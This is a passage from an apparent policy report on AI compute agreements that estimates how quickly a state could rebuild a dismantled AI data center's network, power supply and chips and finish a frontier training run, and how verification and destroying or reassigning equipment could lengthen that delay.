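A state could avoid waiting for large transformers by generating electricity at the site. It would still need smaller transformers to distribute the power, but POWER reports that these have become easier to get.

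Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American operators need one to two years to procure on-site power in ordinary conditions. Turbines of about 50 megawatts or more can take two to three years or longer, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines are available sooner, though their supply is tightening too.

xAI showed how much faster a determined buyer can move. Utilities had indicated that connecting its first chips would take years, according to Cleanview, so the company brought in mobile gas generators and had the site running in four months. Cleanview puts Colossus 1's current on-site generation at about 198 megawatts, which is more than the whole example site needs. For the second cluster, xAI placed turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that the company may have done so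 to get faster approval, which a national government could simply grant.

#### Keeping or losing the grid connection

A new grid connection can take longer to get than any piece of equipment. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take more than 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the average wait for new data centers at one to three years in the United States as a whole, but as much as seven in northern Virginia and ten in the Netherlands.

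A dismantled site normally wouldn't have to join the queue for a grid connection. Removing its transformers leaves the power lines outside in place, and the owner keeps the right to use them unless the state transfers that right to someone else. The long waits therefore apply only if the agreement takes away the connection as well as the equipment.

A rebuilding state could also move the chips to a place that already has power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, to draw on a substation that already serves a Foxconn plant. The town has since banned future data centers. Such local opposition can stop a company, but it would be less of an obstacle for a national government that considered the project urgent.

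The table compares ordinary waits with rough estimates for a state in a hurry. The estimates assume that factories are still producing the equipment.

| Part removed | Ordinary wait for a replacement | In a hurry, parts in storage | In a hurry, parts destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network between pods | Poorly documented | About 1 month | 1–6 months |
| Cooling plant | Poorly documented | 1–3 months | 3–6 months |
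| Large transformers | 2–5 years | 1–3 months | 4–12 months, with diverted transformers or on-site generators |
| On-site generators | 1–2 years, longer for large turbines | 1–3 months | About 4 months with mobile units |
| Grid connection | 1–3 years in the United States, up to 7 in some areas | No wait if the site keeps its connection | Years for new lines; less if the state cuts off another user |
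| Building | 13–42 months for a new site | Not needed | 4–6 months in an existing building |

### Whether power takes longer to restore

Ordinary delivery times suggest that states face a trade-off. Removing the network spares inference but is easy to reverse, whereas removing the power supply lasts longer but also stops inference. This is broadly correct when a private company is rebuilding, because it could reinstall a network in a month or two but might wait more than two years for a transformer.

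For a government, the difference between the time needed to restore power and the time needed to replace the network is much smaller. The long waits for power equipment come mainly from queues, and a government can put itself at the front. With mobile generators, it might restore the example site's power in about four months, while replacing a destroyed network could take one to six months. If the government had kept the transformers in storage, restoring power might take only slightly longer than replacing the network.

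Recovery time also depends on how many sites need power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* projects that American AI data centers will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. No government could find mobile generators for all of them at short notice. But it would need only one or two sites for a single training run, and 150 megawatts is less than 1 percent of the total. Removing power would therefore delay the whole industry's recovery for years, but would delay a single urgent project for much less time.

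#### The United States and China

Removing power would also affect the two leading AI countries differently. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough electricity and land to run every chip it can plausibly produce. The Chinese government can speed up permits and override local objections. China also generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5 percent of American generating capacity but 2.5 percent of China's, according to Epoch AI.

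Dated construction records are harder to find for Chinese AI sites than for American ones, so these national figures can't establish an exact rebuild time. They do suggest that China could find replacement power more easily than the United States. Many critical transformer parts also come from China. If both countries removed the same power equipment, the United States might take longer to recover, and American negotiators would have reason to object.

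A country with its own makers of fast switches could replace destroyed network parts sooner than a country that had to import them. Equal cuts might therefore leave the two sides with different breakout times, so negotiators would have to compare what each country could rebuild as well as what it had removed.

### Breakout time for the example site

The training run in this calculation uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 13 times as much as the Llama run. Epoch AI's figures imply that xAI used about this much for Grok 4, which was the largest known training run when Epoch AI made the comparison. At 40 percent of peak speed, the example site would need:

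5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or 146 days

Adding this to the rebuild time gives the breakout time if the operator waits until the whole site is ready before training. But the operator could start earlier, using each group of pods as soon as it is connected. The last column of the table assumes that technicians reconnect the site at a steady rate and that every chip joins the run as soon as it is connected.

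| Rebuild time | Breakout time, training after the rebuild | Breakout time, training during the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 176 days, or about 6 months | 161 days, or about 5 months |
| 6 months | 329 days, or about 11 months | 238 days, or about 8 months |
| 24 months | 876 days, or about 29 months | 462 days, or about 15 months |

In the six-month case, on average half the chips are working during the rebuild, so in 183 days the site does as much training as it would in about 91 days at full size. The remaining work takes another 55 days. In the 24-month case, the run finishes with only about 63 percent of the chips connected, before the rebuild is complete.

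The savings would be smaller in practice, because adding chips to a run in progress takes engineering work and equipment arrives in batches. Many pods might go without power for months until a large transformer could supply them all at once. Still, a state that planned for 29 months of warning could get little more than half of that.

#### Rebuilding only part of the site

Restoring half the site doubles the length of the training run to 293 days. If the state could do this within one month, its breakout time would be 323 days, almost the same as if it spent six months restoring the whole site. The run alone would take about 19 months with a quarter of the site and four years with a tenth.

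Spare equipment would make partial rebuilding more attractive. If cloud companies' spares could reconnect half of the site after one month, and newly made parts for the rest arrived after six months, the operator would finish the run after about 253 days. That is two and a half months sooner than if it had waited for all the equipment. An agreement that requires states to destroy their removed switches should therefore also count the spares held elsewhere.

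Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that an operator can compensate for slower training under a bandwidth limit by training for longer. They don't consider this a major problem if the limit slows a run a hundredfold. After a partial rebuild, though, the slowdown might be only twofold or fourfold, and a government could easily accept that.

#### Larger sites and better methods

In the one-month case, most of the breakout time is the 146 days of training, which would take just as long if nothing had been dismantled. Training time falls as sites grow. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, eleven times the example site. At the same efficiency, it could complete the run in 13 days. With a one-month rebuild, its breakout time would be about six weeks, though a larger site would probably take longer to reconnect.

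Smaller runs also shorten the warning time. At 40 percent of peak speed, the example site could repeat the Llama run in about 11 days, so a state that could rebuild in a month would need only about 41 days to rebuild and finish the run.

Better training methods have the same effect, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation. If researchers halved the requirement three times, the 146-day run would take 18 days. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a durable halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, so that progress in one doesn't offset restrictions on another. With dismantlement alone, other states would have less warning with each year that research continued.

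#### When the warning starts

Breakout time begins with the decision to rebuild, but other states can't respond until they notice. They know immediately if a government openly expels inspectors, whereas if it tries to reconnect pods in secret, the time they have to respond shrinks by however long inspectors take to find out.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite images of Colossus and a data center in the United Arab Emirates with the milestones their owners announced. The same approach could reveal the return of power and cooling equipment but not of network switches, so a measure that dismantles networks depends more on inspectors and cameras.

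### Easy reversal as an advantage and a weakness

Scher and Thiergart count easy reversal partly as an advantage. It would allow large training runs to resume if they one day became safe, and regulators could adjust the limits as technology changed, which isn't possible when a manufacturer has built them into the chips. Being able to leave easily might also make governments more willing to join.

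The breakout figures support the judgement that restrictions meant to last for decades would have to be more permanent than the removal of networking equipment. If a new government could train a frontier model within six months of taking office, a dismantled network would offer little protection against a change in policy.

Scher and Thiergart add that other forms of verification have the same problem over such long periods. Restrictions built into chips, for example, would weaken if a state had years to develop and manufacture unrestricted chips. Dismantlement is therefore about as fragile as other methods in the long run, but it can fail sooner because a state can install switches much faster than it can build a chip industry.

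Software limits are even easier to remove. An operator could presumably delete one in less than the couple of person-weeks that Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow for installing it. The breakout time would then be little more than the length of the training run. Removing switches adds perhaps a month if the parts are in storage, which is a modest improvement.

Whether a short rebuild time is desirable depends partly on what states fear. If one side cheats, a rival that can rebuild in a month can respond before it falls far behind, and that prospect might discourage cheating. But if both sides can rebuild that quickly, each also has reason to start early when it suspects the other. A longer rebuild time gives diplomats more time to settle a dispute before either side finishes training, if the delay is similar for both.

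### Replacing destroyed chips

If chip factories kept running, breakout time might be no longer after destroying the chips than after destroying the network. A state with priority for the factories' output could replace the example site's computing equipment within months, and xAI's experience suggests that installing it could take only weeks.

Rebuilding would take much longer for a state without access to those factories. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced only 1 to 4 percent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and would produce 1 to 2 percent as many in 2026. (The American figure covers American companies' chips, most of which are made abroad.) China could replace a few sites' worth of chips if it gave them priority, but it would struggle to replace all of its imported hardware.

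If an agreement closed chip factories everywhere, destroying the existing chips would delay any large training run until someone reopened or rebuilt the factories. Destroying only the network couldn't delay a run that long, because the chips would still exist and companies would still make ordinary networking equipment. States that need certainty for decades therefore have a stronger reason to destroy chips than states that want a pause of a few years.

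### Lengthening the delay

The simplest way to lengthen the delay is to destroy the removed switches and optical modules instead of storing them. By the estimates above, this could increase the network's rebuild time from one month to as much as six. But if a government can take replacements from ordinary data centers, destroying the parts may give other states only a few more weeks.

Controlling the production of switches would make destruction more effective. The fastest switches contain advanced chips, so states that already controlled the chip factories could limit the supply of switches there. They could allow companies to buy new switches only in exchange for broken ones and require them to declare their spares. These rules would burden the whole cloud industry, and they would have to cover older switches too, because a large run can manage with a fraction of the original network's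 speed. Even then, a government could shut down some ordinary services and use their equipment for training.

A state could also give the site's power connection to other users. The 150 megawatts might go to a factory or a new housing development, and utilities short of transformers could use the ones removed from the site. To rebuild, the government would have to find power elsewhere or cut those users off. It could cut them off by decree, so the obstacle is more political than physical, but doing so would be unpopular, and other states would probably notice.

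This works only if the chips no longer need the electricity. Pods that serve users draw nearly as much power after dismantling as before, so the owner would have to switch them off or move them. If the owner moved them to many small declared sites, inference could continue while someone else used the original power connection. Restoring the cluster would then require finding 150 megawatts, bringing back 12,500 servers and replacing the network.

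The state might instead link the small sites by fiber. It would still have to restore the network inside each site, but it wouldn't need a new power supply. Giving away the power connection therefore adds a reliable delay only if inspectors also control the links between sites. They would also have to watch roughly a hundred sites of eight pods each instead of a single site.
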